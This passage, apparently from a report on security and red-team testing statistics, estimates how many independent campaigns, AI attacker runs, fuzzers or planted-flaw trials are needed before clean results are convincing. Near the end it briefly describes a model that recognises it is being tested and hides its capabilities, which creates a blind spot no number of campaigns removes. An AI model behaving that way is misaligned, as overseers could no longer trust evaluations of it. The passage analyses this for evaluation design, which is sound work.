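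The testers' experience and the hours they worked are poor guides to q. When researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known flaws, none found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily better. Those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones. Among Lin and colleagues' ten professionals, time spent actively working did not correlate with success. Finifter found no more flaws in his slower reviews than in his faster ones, though nine reviews are too few to rule out a difference. He also read seven of the nine sites faster than the 200 to 500 lines an hour that is normal by one rule of thumb.

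### The same attacker a hundred times

An AI agent can attack the same system repeatedly with no memory of earlier attempts, which a human tester can't do. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, used this to measure how much luck affects a single run. The target was a server with three deliberate flaws: a shop website that leaks its database, a login with an easily guessed password, and a file store that lets anyone read confidential files. Four language models each attacked it 100 times, with at most 25 steps per run.

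| Model | Broke all three | Broke two | Broke one | Broke none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 2 | 6 | 31 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 38 | 6 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 | 36 | 18 | 21 |

The last column shows how many runs gave a clean result for a server with three flaws. This happened in 60 of 400 runs, so an owner who relied on one run would have had about a 15 percent chance of missing all three flaws. Which model is the best tester depends on whether the goal is to find at least one flaw or all of them. GPT-4o-mini always found at least one, but it missed one or more in 44 runs. Gemini found nothing in eight runs but was the most likely to find all three.

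Anthropic's servers were overloaded while Erdem was collecting data, which cut short 39 of Claude's 100 runs, including all 31 that found nothing. In each of the other 61, Claude broke all three services. Its rate of full success is 61 percent counting the interrupted runs and 100 percent without them. In an earlier draft, Erdem mistook these errors for safety refusals, and he found the real cause only when he checked the full logs.

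The other models failed in different ways. Qwen declared the job finished too early in 52 runs, and GPT-4o-mini ran out of steps in 23. Each model also had its own strengths. Qwen broke the shop's database in 44 percent of runs and the file store in 79 percent. If its runs were independent, an owner would need six runs for a 95 percent chance of finding the database flaw and two for the file store flaw.

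This experiment has several limitations. It used one target with simple flaws, and the instructions told the models which stages to go through and which tools to use, so the rates are probably higher than they would be on a real system. The models also had different settings. Claude ran at a higher temperature, which makes answers more random, and Qwen could see the whole history of its attack while the others saw only the last few exchanges. The program that attacked the database kept results from earlier runs, so later runs did not start completely fresh. Erdem estimates that this saved at most 30 seconds per run and did not change the number of steps.

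Repeated runs show how often a model misses a flaw it can find. If the attack needs a tool the model doesn't have, running the model a hundred times won't reveal the flaw.

### Measuring q with planted flaws

An owner can estimate how often testers miss a flaw by planting flaws and counting how many they find. A list of flaws found in ordinary tests isn't enough, because it leaves out any that all the testers missed. The retailer from the earlier example could make several copies of its chatbot and change one line in some of them, so that a certain kind of question reveals another customer's address. Teams would test the copies without knowing which ones had the flaw, with the same access and two weeks of work as for the real chatbot. The share of flawed copies in which a team finds the flaw is an estimate of q. If the original chatbot is sound, the unaltered copies show how often teams report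 a flaw that isn't there.

The owner needs to plant quite a few flaws. With only five, a team with a q of 55 percent would still find them all about one time in 20. If a team finds ten out of ten, the 95 percent lower bound on q is 74 percent, and if it finds 30 out of 30, the bound is just over 90 percent. Here too, the bound applies only to flaws like the planted ones.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, planted flaws on a large scale for its AI Cyber Challenge. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) calls it the largest competition so far for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. The final, in August 2025, used 54 million lines of real open-source software. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), which describes one of the competing systems, competitors had no internet access apart from approved language models and the resources they needed to build their systems.

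The seven finalists together found 54 planted flaws, but published accounts disagree on how many there were. DARPA staff have put the total at 70, which gives a success rate of 77 percent, the figure the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported at the time. DARPA now gives 86 percent. *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, a report from the US health research agency ARPA-H, lists 63 challenges, and 54 out of 63 is 86 percent. Together, the seven systems therefore missed either nine or 16 planted flaws.

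These are combined results, and a single system would have found fewer flaws. If all seven systems were equally good, all the flaws equally hard to find and the misses independent, each system would have had a q of 19 to 24 percent. But if most of the flaws were easy and a few were nearly impossible, each system could have found most of them and the combined result would be the same. Estimating how much one campaign would find therefore requires each team's separate results.

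The value of q can also change quickly. In the semifinal a year earlier, 42 teams together found 22 of 59 planted flaws, or 37 percent, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. The two rounds used different challenges, so the rates are not strictly comparable, but a q measured for an automated system in 2024 would probably be too low for its 2025 successor.

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. People who plant a flaw have to know that it works, so they tend to choose familiar kinds of mistake in parts of the program that testers can reach. In DARPA's final, competitors proved a flaw by supplying an input that made the program crash, so the contest didn't suit flaws that show one customer another's data without a crash. Some challenges gave competitors a recent code change to examine, which narrowed the search. The organisers had adapted the challenges from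 projects in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. Years of automated testing had already missed the natural flaws in those projects, while the planted ones were new. The finalists found 18 natural flaws, but nobody knows how many were there, so we can't calculate a success rate to compare with the one for planted flaws.

A planted flaw may also be harder to find than a natural one. Programmers tend to repeat their mistakes, as on the site that had no protection against cross-site scripting, so a tester who misses one instance can still discover the problem from another. A planted flaw usually occurs only once, and an expert who wants to challenge the testers may make it harder to spot than an accidental one. But natural flaws can be subtle too. For 30 of the 91 flaws that Finifter and Wagner recorded, the programmers had used the right protection elsewhere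 on the same site but forgotten it in one place, and a reviewer can easily overlook such an omission.

Testers who know that flaws have been planted also have a reason to keep looking, so they will probably search longer than a team that has found nothing after three days on a system it believes to be sound. An owner can reduce this effect by mixing flawed copies into ordinary work without announcing them, if the contract allows it.

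Owners can instead use real flaws by giving testers an old version of the system from before a known flaw was repaired. This avoids the problem of artificial flaws, but the testers may already have read about the repair, and a language model may have seen it in training. This method also uses only flaws that someone managed to find, so it can make testers look better than they are.

### From a miss rate to a number of campaigns

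With an estimate of q, we can calculate how many independent campaigns would reduce the chance of missing a flaw to 5 percent. Finifter and Wagner's results show how much the answer depends on which flaws we count. We can treat the flaws the scanner found as a list of known flaws and calculate how many reviewers like Finifter it would take to find a flaw of that kind.

| Scanner's flaws that we count | Finifter also found | Estimated q | Reviews needed |
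|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 19 of 39 | 49% | 5 |
| All except those in framework code | 19 of 31 | 61% | 4 |
| All except those on the site with the most flaws | 1 of 18 | 6% | 53 |

The first row includes flaws in framework code. If the reviewers' job does not include that code, it is fairer to leave those flaws out, and four reviews are then enough.

The last row leaves out a site where the same mistake occurred repeatedly. A careful team has probably avoided that kind of mistake, so the other eight sites are a better guide to its software. One find out of 18 is very little data, so the 95 percent confidence interval for q is wide, from about 0.1 to 27 percent. Even if q were 27 percent, the owner would need ten reviews.

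Finifter took just under three hours per site on average, so five reviews of one site would take about 15 hours and 53 reviews would take more than 150. These figures are for flaws that a scanner can detect. The scanner missed every case of insecure password storage, for example, so we can't use its list to estimate how often a reviewer would miss one.

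## When do several campaigns count as several?

The estimates of five or 53 reviews assume that a second reviewer is as likely to find a flaw the first one missed as any other flaw. This can be wrong even if the two reviewers never meet. If the first reviewer missed a flaw because it is hard to find, the second will probably miss it too, so their two clean results are weaker evidence than the formula implies.

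### Programs that failed together

A well-known experiment on this question comes from N-version programming, a software engineering method in which several people or teams write the same program separately. The system runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. The hope is that different programmers will make different mistakes. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a thousand, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

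Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine, each write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult any books but were not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, because a shared set might have filtered out mistakes the programs had in common. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million new cases and compared the answers with those of another program that had already been run on several million.

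The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07 percent. If the failures had been independent, we would have expected fewer than 130 cases of two or more programs failing together, but there were 1,255. We would have expected less than one case of three or more failing together, but there were 704, including two in which eight failed.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found occurred in more than one program. For example, some students checked whether three points lay on a straight line by calculating the angle at one of them. They remembered that an angle of zero means a straight line but forgot that 180 degrees does too. All the common faults involved programs from both universities, so having students work in different places did not prevent them from making the same mistakes.

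The extra versions were still useful. In a million cases, a single program failed about 700 times on average, and a group of three deciding by majority vote failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed about once.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and three of his former students objected that Knight and Leveson had measured only their own "casual programming process". They said that the problem was too small, the testing inadequate and the rules for keeping programmers apart too loose, and that their own experiments had given different results. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the latest UCLA experiment had counted identical faults, and that they could find no sign that anyone had tested whether its programs failed independently. Counting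 identical faults is not enough, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They also cited a NASA experiment with 20 programs, which rejected independence too, though it used methods close to UCLA's and had one of the critics on its team.

The reply is convincing on whether the failures were independent, but it doesn't establish how strongly failures would coincide in other software. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they had used. Independence is also difficult to check case by case. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming it for programs that have to be extremely reliable. Checking is harder still for security testers, because they have no record of the flaws that every team missed.

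### Hard flaws and easy flaws

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains how programs can fail together even if their programmers have no contact. It uses the example of two similar coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40 percent of the time, under another it lands tails 60 percent of the time, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails in 26 percent of tosses, the average of 0.4 × 0.4 and 0.6 × 0.6, rather than the 25 percent expected if they were independent. Neither coin affects the other, but a tail on the first is a sign that the condition favours tails, which makes a tail on the second more likely.

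For programs, the condition is the input, and some inputs are harder to handle than others. Eckhardt and Lee proved that separately written programs fail independently, on average, only if all inputs are equally hard. In their hypothetical but plausible example, difficulty varies across inputs and programs fail on average twice in 10,000 inputs. Getting the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion took 17 versions, compared with five if failures were assumed to be independent.

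Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the same reasoning to repeated searches for faults in a single program, which is much closer to repeated security tests. Let m be the chance that a campaign misses a particular flaw, so m = 1 − q. The chance that two campaigns of the same kind both miss a randomly chosen flaw is the average of m<sup>2</sup>, which equals

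(average of m)<sup>2</sup> + variance of m.

Assuming independence gives only the first term. The variance measures how much m differs between flaws, and it can't be negative, so the assumption is too optimistic unless all flaws are equally hard to find.

Suppose half of the possible flaws are easy, and a campaign finds each of them 90 percent of the time, while the other half are hard, and a campaign finds each of them 10 percent of the time. The average q is 50 percent, so if two campaigns were independent, they would have a 25 percent chance of both missing a flaw. The actual chance is 41 percent. If the first team missed the flaw, it is probably a hard one, and the second team has an 82 percent chance of missing it too.

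Now suppose that flaws come in all degrees of difficulty, with every value of q from 0 to 1 equally common. To find the chance that all n campaigns miss a flaw, we average (1 − q)<sup>n</sup> over these values:

∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> (1 − q)<sup>n</sup> dq = 1/(n + 1).

One campaign misses half of the flaws, the same as if q were 0.5 for every flaw. But reducing the chance of a miss to 5 percent takes 19 campaigns instead of five, and reducing it to 1 percent takes 99 instead of seven. Each clean campaign makes it more likely that any remaining flaw is hard to find. If 18 campaigns have missed a flaw, the nineteenth has only a one in 20 chance of finding it.

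### Different methods

The obvious remedy is to hire a second team that finds different things hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs written by deliberately different methods. For two methods of testing, A and B, the chance that both miss a random flaw is

(average of m<sub>A</sub>) × (average of m<sub>B</sub>) + covariance of m<sub>A</sub> and m<sub>B</sub>.

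The covariance is positive if the same flaws tend to be hard to find with both methods. It is negative if flaws that are hard to find with one method tend to be easy to find with the other, and then the two campaigns together are less likely to miss a flaw than two independent campaigns would be.

In the earlier example, suppose that A easily finds coding mistakes but usually misses design mistakes, and that method B has the opposite strengths. Two campaigns with A both miss a flaw 41 percent of the time, but a campaign with A and a campaign with B both miss it only 9 percent of the time.

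A method can also differ from the first but be too weak to help. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, warn that two good but similar methods may work better than a good one paired with a poor one. Suppose method A misses 10 percent of coding mistakes and 30 percent of design mistakes, while method B misses 90 percent and 20 percent, and both kinds of mistake are equally common. The covariance between their miss rates is negative, yet a campaign with each method would together miss 7.5 percent of flaws, while two campaigns with A would miss only 5 percent.

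If the methods are about equally good, spreading the campaigns as evenly as possible works best. With three methods and money for five campaigns, running two with A, two with B and one with C should do better on average than running three with A and one each with B and C.

It is not clear how often covariance is negative. Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation from Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one from an experiment with planted errors, which the 2001 review calls rather contrived. Negative covariance seems more likely in testing than in writing programs, because testing methods can differ more in what they look for. On eight of the nine sites that Finifter and Wagner tested, for instance, only one flaw was found by both the reviewer and the scanner. An owner can also measure each method's strengths directly by planting several kinds of flaw and recording which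 methods find each kind.

### Flaws that no team can see

Some flaws lie in a shared blind spot, where no campaign of a given kind can find them. If every team tests the retailer's chatbot through the chat window, none will discover that the order database exposes addresses through its own interface.

Let b be the fraction of possible flaws, weighted by how likely each is, that are invisible to every campaign of this kind. Every campaign misses those. For the remaining fraction, 1 − b, suppose that each campaign has the same detection probability q and that the misses are independent. The chance that all n campaigns miss a flaw is then

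b + (1 − b)(1 − q)<sup>n</sup>.

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first stays the same, so the total never falls below b.

| Clean campaigns | q = 0.5 for every flaw | All values of q equally common | 10% invisible, q = 0.5 for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 55% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 25% | 21% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 17% | 13% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% | 10.1% |
| 19 | under 0.001% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
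| 100 | practically zero | 1.0% | 10.0% |

After three campaigns, the blind spot looks slightly less serious than a wide spread in how hard flaws are to find. But running more campaigns will eventually find the hard flaws and never those in the blind spot.

The blind spot also limits how much clean results can change our minds. If a sound system always passes, the likelihood ratio can't fall below b. With a b of 10 percent, no number of clean campaigns can cut the odds of a flaw more than tenfold. An owner who started with a 90 percent chance of a flaw would still have a 47 percent chance after a thousand clean campaigns.

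At that point, a different kind of campaign lowers the chance of a miss far more than another of the same kind. After ten campaigns in the last column, an eleventh lowers it from 10.1 to 10.0 percent. A campaign of another kind that finds half of all flaws, including half of the invisible ones, would lower it to 5 percent.

Planted flaws give a rough estimate of b. All seven finalists in DARPA's contest missed the same nine of 63 planted flaws, or the same 16 of 70, depending on which total is right. If no similar system could have found those flaws, b would be 14 or 23 percent, but some of them may only have been hard to find. To show with 95 percent confidence that b is no more than 5 percent, an owner would have to plant 59 flaws and have each one found by at least one team. Even then, whoever plants the flaws may share the testers' blind spot.

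### The design effect

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for trials that come in similar groups, such as interviews with several members of one household. If each group contains k trials and the correlation between trials in the same group is ρ, the design effect is

1 + (k − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective number of independent trials. If ρ is zero, every trial counts fully, and if ρ is one, each group counts as a single trial.

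Suppose the 520 AdvBench prompts consisted of 52 groups of ten similar requests, with a correlation of 0.5 between the answers in each group. The design effect would be 5.5, so the prompts would count as about 95 independent ones. The upper bound on the rate of harmful answers after a clean result would rise from 0.57 percent to about 3.1 percent.

This correction is only a rough guide for clean results, because it is designed for the uncertainty of an average, not the chance that every campaign misses. In the example where all values of q are equally common, the correlation between two campaigns' misses is one third. The 19 campaigns would count as 2.7, which suggests a 15 percent chance that they all miss a flaw, when the true chance is 5 percent. With a 10 percent blind spot, the correction dangerously understates the risk. The correlation is only 1/11, so 100 campaigns would count as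 ten, which suggests about a 0.25 percent chance that they all miss, when the true chance is 10 percent.

Teams can therefore share a serious blind spot even when the correlation between them is modest. For a similar reason, Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe how programs fail together. It is better to ask which flaws the teams would all miss, and why.

### What teams have in common

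| What the teams share | Flaws they may all miss | Remedy | Cost of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Flaws that the tools can't trigger or recognise | Require different tools | More licences, and slower work with unfamiliar tools |
| Brief | Flaws in parts of the system that the brief leaves out | Have someone else write a second brief from the threat model | More of the owner's time, and results that are harder to compare |
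| Time limit | Flaws that take longer to reach | Replace several short campaigns with a long one | Fewer campaigns, and a later release |
| Access | Flaws that show only in the source code or from a staff account | Give one team the code and an account | Greater risk of leaks, and findings that outsiders might never reach |
| Training | Flaws that call for a skill none of the testers learned | Hire from another specialism | Testers whose ability is harder to judge |
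| Incentives | Flaws that are tedious to find and bring no extra pay | Pay one team by results | An unpredictable bill, and disputes about what counts |
| Earlier reports | Flaws in areas that an earlier team called sound | Withhold the reports | Paying again for the same findings |

Changing the brief is probably the cheapest of these remedies. Eight of the 20 flaws that Finifter missed were in code he had not planned to read, so a second reviewer with the same brief, however skilled, would probably have missed them too. Changing the team but keeping the brief, tools and time limit leaves most of the table unchanged.

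Whether to share earlier reports with a new team is a harder choice, because the reports can help or hurt. Suppose a flaw is equally likely to be in the chatbot or the order database, and the first team tested only the chatbot, with a 75 percent chance of finding the flaw if it was there. If the second team sees the report and tests only the database, with the same chance of success, the two teams together miss the flaw 25 percent of the time. If the second team doesn't see the report and tests the chatbot again, they miss the flaw 53 percent of the time.

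But if the first team split its time between the chatbot and the database, with a 50 percent chance of finding a flaw in either, sharing its report can make a miss more likely. If a second team worked the same way without seeing the report, the chance that both teams miss a flaw would be 25 percent. If the second team instead reads that the chatbot is sound and spends all its time on the database, with a 75 percent chance of finding a flaw there, the chance of a miss is 31 percent, because nobody checks whether the first team was wrong about the chatbot.

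A list of what the first team tried is therefore safer to share than the team's opinion of what is secure. The owner can also let the second team work alone for the first week and then hand over the report.

Keeping people apart has drawbacks outside testing too. According to the 2001 review, Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 airliner because this would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. That communication helps catch mistakes in the requirements. If the owner's threat model is wrong, teams that can't talk to the engineers or to each other may all test the wrong thing.

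### Copies of an AI tester

Language models have made it cheap to repeat work that used to need another person. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have begun experimenting with many versions of a program now that models can write them. Owners can likewise run an AI tester a hundred times for less than a second human team would cost.

These runs can be separate, without access to each other's work, but they share the model's knowledge and habits, and usually the same tools and instructions. If a model refuses to attack a network, as two of the agents in Lin and colleagues' study did, other copies with the same instructions will probably refuse too. If the runs also share a judge, any kind of harmful answer it fails to recognise will go unreported in all of them.

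Because runs are cheap, the owner can estimate how hard a flaw is for an AI tester to find by planting one and running the tester against it repeatedly, as in Erdem's experiment. Littlewood and colleagues considered a similar estimate, of how hard each input is, impractical because it would take many separately written programs. If an agent never finds a planted flaw in 20 runs, its q for that flaw is below 14 percent with 95 percent confidence, and more runs are a poor way to look for flaws of that kind.

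Using two models helps only if they have different blind spots. Suppose each model can never find 20 percent of flaws and finds each of the others in half of its runs. The owner can afford ten runs:

| Ten runs | Chance that all miss |
|---|---|
| All with one model | 20.1% |
| Five each with two models that have the same blind spot | 20.1% |
| Five each, where half of each model's blind spot is also in the other's | 10.7% |
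| Five each, where the blind spots are unrelated | 5.1% |

To find out which row applies, the owner has to run both models on the same planted flaws and count the ones that neither ever finds. Knowing that the models come from different companies isn't enough, because they may have learned from much of the same public text. Knight and Leveson's students lived 3,000 miles apart and still made the same mistakes.

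Campaigns against an AI model can also fail together because of the model itself. Kaur considers a model that infers it is being tested and responds with a single strategy, such as hiding what it can do. Every team sees the results of that one strategy, so their combined evidence can't reveal more about the model than the strategy does. We can treat this as a blind spot. If 30 percent of unacceptable models would recognise every test and behave well throughout, clean campaigns could never cut the odds that a model is unacceptable to less than 30 percent of their starting value. A 50 percent chance would fall to 23 percent at best, even if the testers had nothing in common.

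## How much can remain undiscovered after a thorough search?

Researchers have several ways to estimate how many flaws a search has missed. They use evidence such as which code the testers ran, which minor problems the testers reported and how often the same things kept turning up, because clean results alone don't show how many flaws remain.

### What coverage measures

Ideally, coverage would be the share of all possible attacks that the testers tried. Nobody can list all possible attacks, so people measure something they can count instead.

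| Measure | What it counts | What a figure of 100% can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Statements or branches that ran at least once | A line that fails only with certain values |
| States | Situations the system has been in, such as "logged in with an empty basket" | A flaw that appears only when states follow one another in an unusual order |
| Attack types | Entries on a list of known attacks that the testers tried | An attack that is not on the list, or one that the testers tried too briefly |

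Suppose the retailer's website divides the price of an order by the number of items. A test with two items runs that line of code, so the line counts as covered, but the test misses the bug because the program crashes only when the number of items is zero.

Code coverage is even less informative for a language model, which runs almost the same code whatever the prompt. Testers can count attack types instead. Suppose a list has 20 attack types, and an attacker could write each in ten languages and put it in five places, such as the chat window or a product review, giving 1,000 combinations. A team that tries each type once, in English and in the chat window, has covered every attack type but only 2 percent of the combinations.

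Calculating how much of the reachable code a fuzzer has covered also requires knowing the total amount of reachable code, which may be unknown. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023), in *Reachable Coverage*, point out that no method can decide in general whether a piece of code is reachable. If a fuzzer covers 80 percent of a program, the remaining 20 percent may be code that an attacker could run or code that can never run.

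Equal coverage figures can also describe very different searches. *SBFT Tool Competition 2025 Fuzzing Track* (2025) notes that two fuzzers could in theory cover the same amount of code and have almost none of it in common. If two teams each cover half of a system, together they may have covered anywhere from half of it to all of it. The owner can find out only by comparing lists of what each team covered.

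### Code coverage as a guide to bugs

A fuzzer can't find a bug in code it never runs, so it seems reasonable to prefer the fuzzer that runs more code. Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, tested this with ten fuzzers and 24 open-source programs. They ran each fuzzer on each program 20 times, for 23 hours each time.

The more code a fuzzer covered, the more bugs it found, with an average correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean that the two always rise together. But when Böhme and colleagues ranked the fuzzers by coverage and then by bugs, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.50. Even when two fuzzers clearly differed on both measures, the one that covered more code found fewer bugs on some programs, usually 10 to 20 percent of them. Coverage and bugs both increase as any fuzzer keeps running, so they can be strongly correlated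 even if the fuzzer that covers the most code isn't the one that finds the most bugs.

Code coverage that has stopped rising is weak evidence that no bugs remain. Tests often run a faulty line without triggering the bug, because some bugs appear only after the program has run a particular sequence of statements. In their first 15 minutes, the fuzzers covered most of the code they would ever cover, but they kept finding bugs long afterwards. In an earlier experiment with random testing, more than half of the bugs turned up while branch coverage rose only from 90 to 94 percent.

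Böhme and colleagues chose 24 programs from projects with a history of many bugs, yet the fuzzers found no bugs in seven of them, even after 200 campaigns on each.

A later study partly supports using coverage to rank fuzzers. In *In Bugs We Trust?*, Madadi, Lee and colleagues (2026) suspected that the bug rankings were unreliable, because bugs are rare and a fuzzer may do well on one program by luck. They repeatedly split 16 of the benchmarks into two random halves and ranked nine of the fuzzers on each half. The bug rankings from the two halves had an average correlation of only 0.37, compared with 0.84 for the coverage rankings. Coverage on one half also predicted the bug ranking on the other half better than bugs did, with a correlation of 0.63.

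Magma is a set of programs into which researchers put 138 real bugs from older versions. On Magma, coverage and bugs found predicted the fuzzers' bug ranking about equally well (0.61 and 0.60). Coverage is therefore a reasonable way to choose between fuzzers, though it doesn't measure how many bugs remain.

Madadi and colleagues also compared fuzzer rankings from single programs. In the first set, the ranking by bugs found in one program had a correlation of 0.07 with the ranking in another, which is close to random. If a fuzzer found the most bugs in one program, an owner has almost no reason to expect it to do best on another.

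### Estimating what two teams missed

When two teams do find flaws, the owner can estimate how many they missed with capture-recapture, the method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws. If it also found half of all the flaws, there must be about 20 in total. The general formula is

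total ≈ (first list × second list) / overlap = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20.

The two teams together found 16 different flaws, so about four remain. This estimate depends on several assumptions:

- **Both teams test the same system.** If the owner repairs some of the first team's flaws before the second team starts, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high.
- **The searches are independent.** Teams with different methods may overlap less than chance would predict. For the eight websites where Finifter's 41 flaws and the scanner's 18 had only one in common, the formula gives 738 flaws, which mostly reflects how differently the two searched.
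- **All flaws are equally easy to find.** Suppose there are really 60 flaws, of which each team finds ten easy ones 80 percent of the time and 50 hard ones 5 percent of the time. On average, each team will find 10.5 flaws, with about 6.5 in common. The formula then suggests that two or three remain, when the true number is about 45.
- **The owner can tell which flaws are the same.** If two of the six matches in the first example are really different flaws, the estimated total rises from 20 to 30, and the number left from four to 12.

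The third assumption is the most dangerous for security, because it almost never holds and makes the owner too confident. The fourth causes trouble even in automated testing. In an experiment for *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), a fuzzer reported 57,142 crashes of one program that a standard method counted as unique, but nine repairs fixed them all. Böhme and colleagues started with 341,595 bug reports, which software sorted into 409 groups. Two engineers then compared the groups by hand and found 235 different bugs.

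### When both teams find nothing

If both teams find nothing, the formula becomes (0 × 0) / 0, which is undefined. A common correction adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result. It changes the estimate in the first example from 20 to 19.4. After two clean campaigns, it gives an estimate of zero flaws, as it would if neither team had done any testing.

When campaigns come back clean, testers therefore have to count something else, such as minor findings. Suppose neither team can make the retailer's chatbot leak an address, but they report 12 and 10 minor flaws, such as error messages that reveal too much, with 6 in common. The first team found 6 of the second team's 10, or 60 percent, and the second found 6 of the first team's 12, or 50 percent. If an address leak is about as easy to find as a minor flaw, and the searches are independent, both teams would miss it 0.4 × 0.5 =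 20 percent of the time.

This gives the owner a rough detection probability without planting flaws. But serious flaws may be harder to find than minor ones. If each team is only half as likely to find an address leak as a minor flaw, both will miss the leak 52.5 percent of the time. The method also fails if the teams didn't record every minor flaw they found.

Testers can also count every distinct behaviour they see in the system, including behaviour that isn't a flaw. If they are still seeing new behaviour on the last day, they have probably not finished exploring.

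### The chance of seeing something new

During the Second World War, Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good needed to estimate the probability of events that had never occurred, as part of their work on the German navy's Enigma machine. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* explains how their method applies to a fuzzer that has found no vulnerability. Suppose the fuzzer has tried n inputs, and f<sub>1</sub> of the behaviours it has seen occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input will show a new behaviour is

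f<sub>1</sub> / n.

The reason is that, if each input shows one behaviour, f<sub>1</sub> of the n inputs showed something that none of the others did. An input picked at random from the n therefore has an f<sub>1</sub>/n chance of being one of these, and the next input should be about as likely to show something new.

Böhme built a larger framework on this idea that treats a program's behaviours as species in a rainforest and each input as a captured insect. A behaviour can be any distinct thing the program does, such as running a particular branch or leaking a particular piece of data. In *STADS*, he ran the fuzzer AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a program that reads images, and found no crashes. The behaviours in this test were paths through the code.

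| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 1 in 142,000 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Expected time until the next new path | 1.6 minutes | 15 minutes |

A first crash would count as new behaviour, so after 24 hours the chance that the next input would cause a crash was at most about 1 in 1.3 million.

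The rule of three requires independent inputs, and AFL's are not independent because it builds new ones from those that reached new code. If they were independent, 124.8 million inputs without a crash would give a much lower limit, with a 95 percent upper bound of one in 42 million on the chance that an input causes a crash. The Good-Turing estimate is useful mainly because it shows whether the fuzzer is still reaching new code, where it may find a crash.

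Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, adds that the limit covers only flaws that the testing program can recognise.

The owner must also decide what counts as a separate behaviour. Suppose an AI tester holds 1,000 separate conversations with the retailer's chatbot, and someone sorts them by what the chatbot did, such as refusing or offering a refund. If 20 kinds of conversation occurred only once, the chance that the next conversation will be a new kind is about 2 percent. With finer sorting, 200 kinds might occur only once, and the estimate would rise to 20 percent. If the only kinds are "leaked an address" and "did not leak an address", a clean record gives an estimate of zero. The rule of three is safer in that case, and puts the upper bound on the chance of a leak at 0.3 percent.

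How many behaviours remain is harder to estimate than how soon the next one will appear. Böhme used an ecological estimator called Chao1, which adds f<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> / (2f<sub>2</sub>) to the number of behaviours already seen, where f<sub>1</sub> and f<sub>2</sub> are the numbers seen exactly once and exactly twice. After 24 hours, AFL had found about 5,100 paths, 42 of them exactly twice. The Chao1 estimate of the total was about 5,200, so AFL seemed to have found 98 percent of the paths it could ever find. By the end of the week it had found 5,392, so the estimate was too low. The Good-Turing estimate did better. It was one new path per 1.3 million inputs, and over the next six days AFL found one per 2.8 million on average.

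### Testers that learn as they go

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that the next input comes from the same source as the earlier ones. A blackbox fuzzer fits this assumption because it ignores how the program responds. A greybox fuzzer such as AFL doesn't, because it keeps any input that reached new code and makes variations of it. Its chance of finding a particular error therefore rises during the campaign. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this adaptive bias and proposes estimators that allow for it.

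In Böhme's test on libjpeg-turbo, AFL had run 70.5 percent of the program's statements after ten minutes, and the forecast for five minutes later was 71.7 percent. The actual figure was 83.3 percent, because AFL had found a way into a large unexplored part of the program. After the first hour, most of the forecasts were within one percentage point. A human tester could make a similar sudden advance by working out how the login system creates its passwords after three days of learning nothing.

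Another problem is that pieces of code depend on one another, which makes the estimate too high. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) describes a chain of limits. The chance that the next input reveals a bug is at most the chance that it covers new code, which is at most the average number of new pieces of code per input. The Good-Turing formula estimates that average when each piece of code counts as a behaviour. Suppose one input in a million reaches a function with 50 pieces of code that no other input reaches. All 50 count as seen once, so the estimate is 50 in a million, even though only one of the million inputs did anything new. An owner who relies on this figure may keep paying for a search that is nearly finished.

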